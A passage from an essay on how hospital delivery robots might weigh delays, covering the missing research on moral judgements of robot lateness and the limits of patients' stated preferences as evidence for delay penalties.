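No experiment seems to have varied how late a robot is and asked people how wrong the delay was. The studies of waiting measure satisfaction or trust, while the studies of blame concern accidents, miscounts and failed tasks. Researchers could describe deliveries that are 1, 10, 20 and 40 minutes late, vary the reason and the warning, and ask separately about annoyance, trust, wrongness and who is to blame. Until someone does this, we have no direct evidence on whether people's moral judgements of a late robot follow any of the penalty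 curves.

### Preferences as evidence

A hospital could instead fit its penalty to patients' preferences, much as the driving studies learned weights from people's choices. Preferences are good evidence of some things, since a patient usually knows better than an engineer how unpleasant a wait is and whether a warning would have helped.

Patients' ratings are weaker evidence of moral weight, because patients may prefer to have their own medicine first, however urgent the other deliveries are. Asking them to compare two strangers' delays would reduce this bias, and asking "which delay is more serious?" instead of "which would you prefer?" would get closer to a moral judgement. Ratings also change with things that don't affect the delay. Based on Kim and colleagues' results, a hospital could improve its ratings for speed by showing patients a video of the robot, without delivering anything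 sooner.

Patients who are used to poor service may also say that a long wait doesn't bother them. A planner that learned from their answers would give their delays a low weight and make them wait longer next time.
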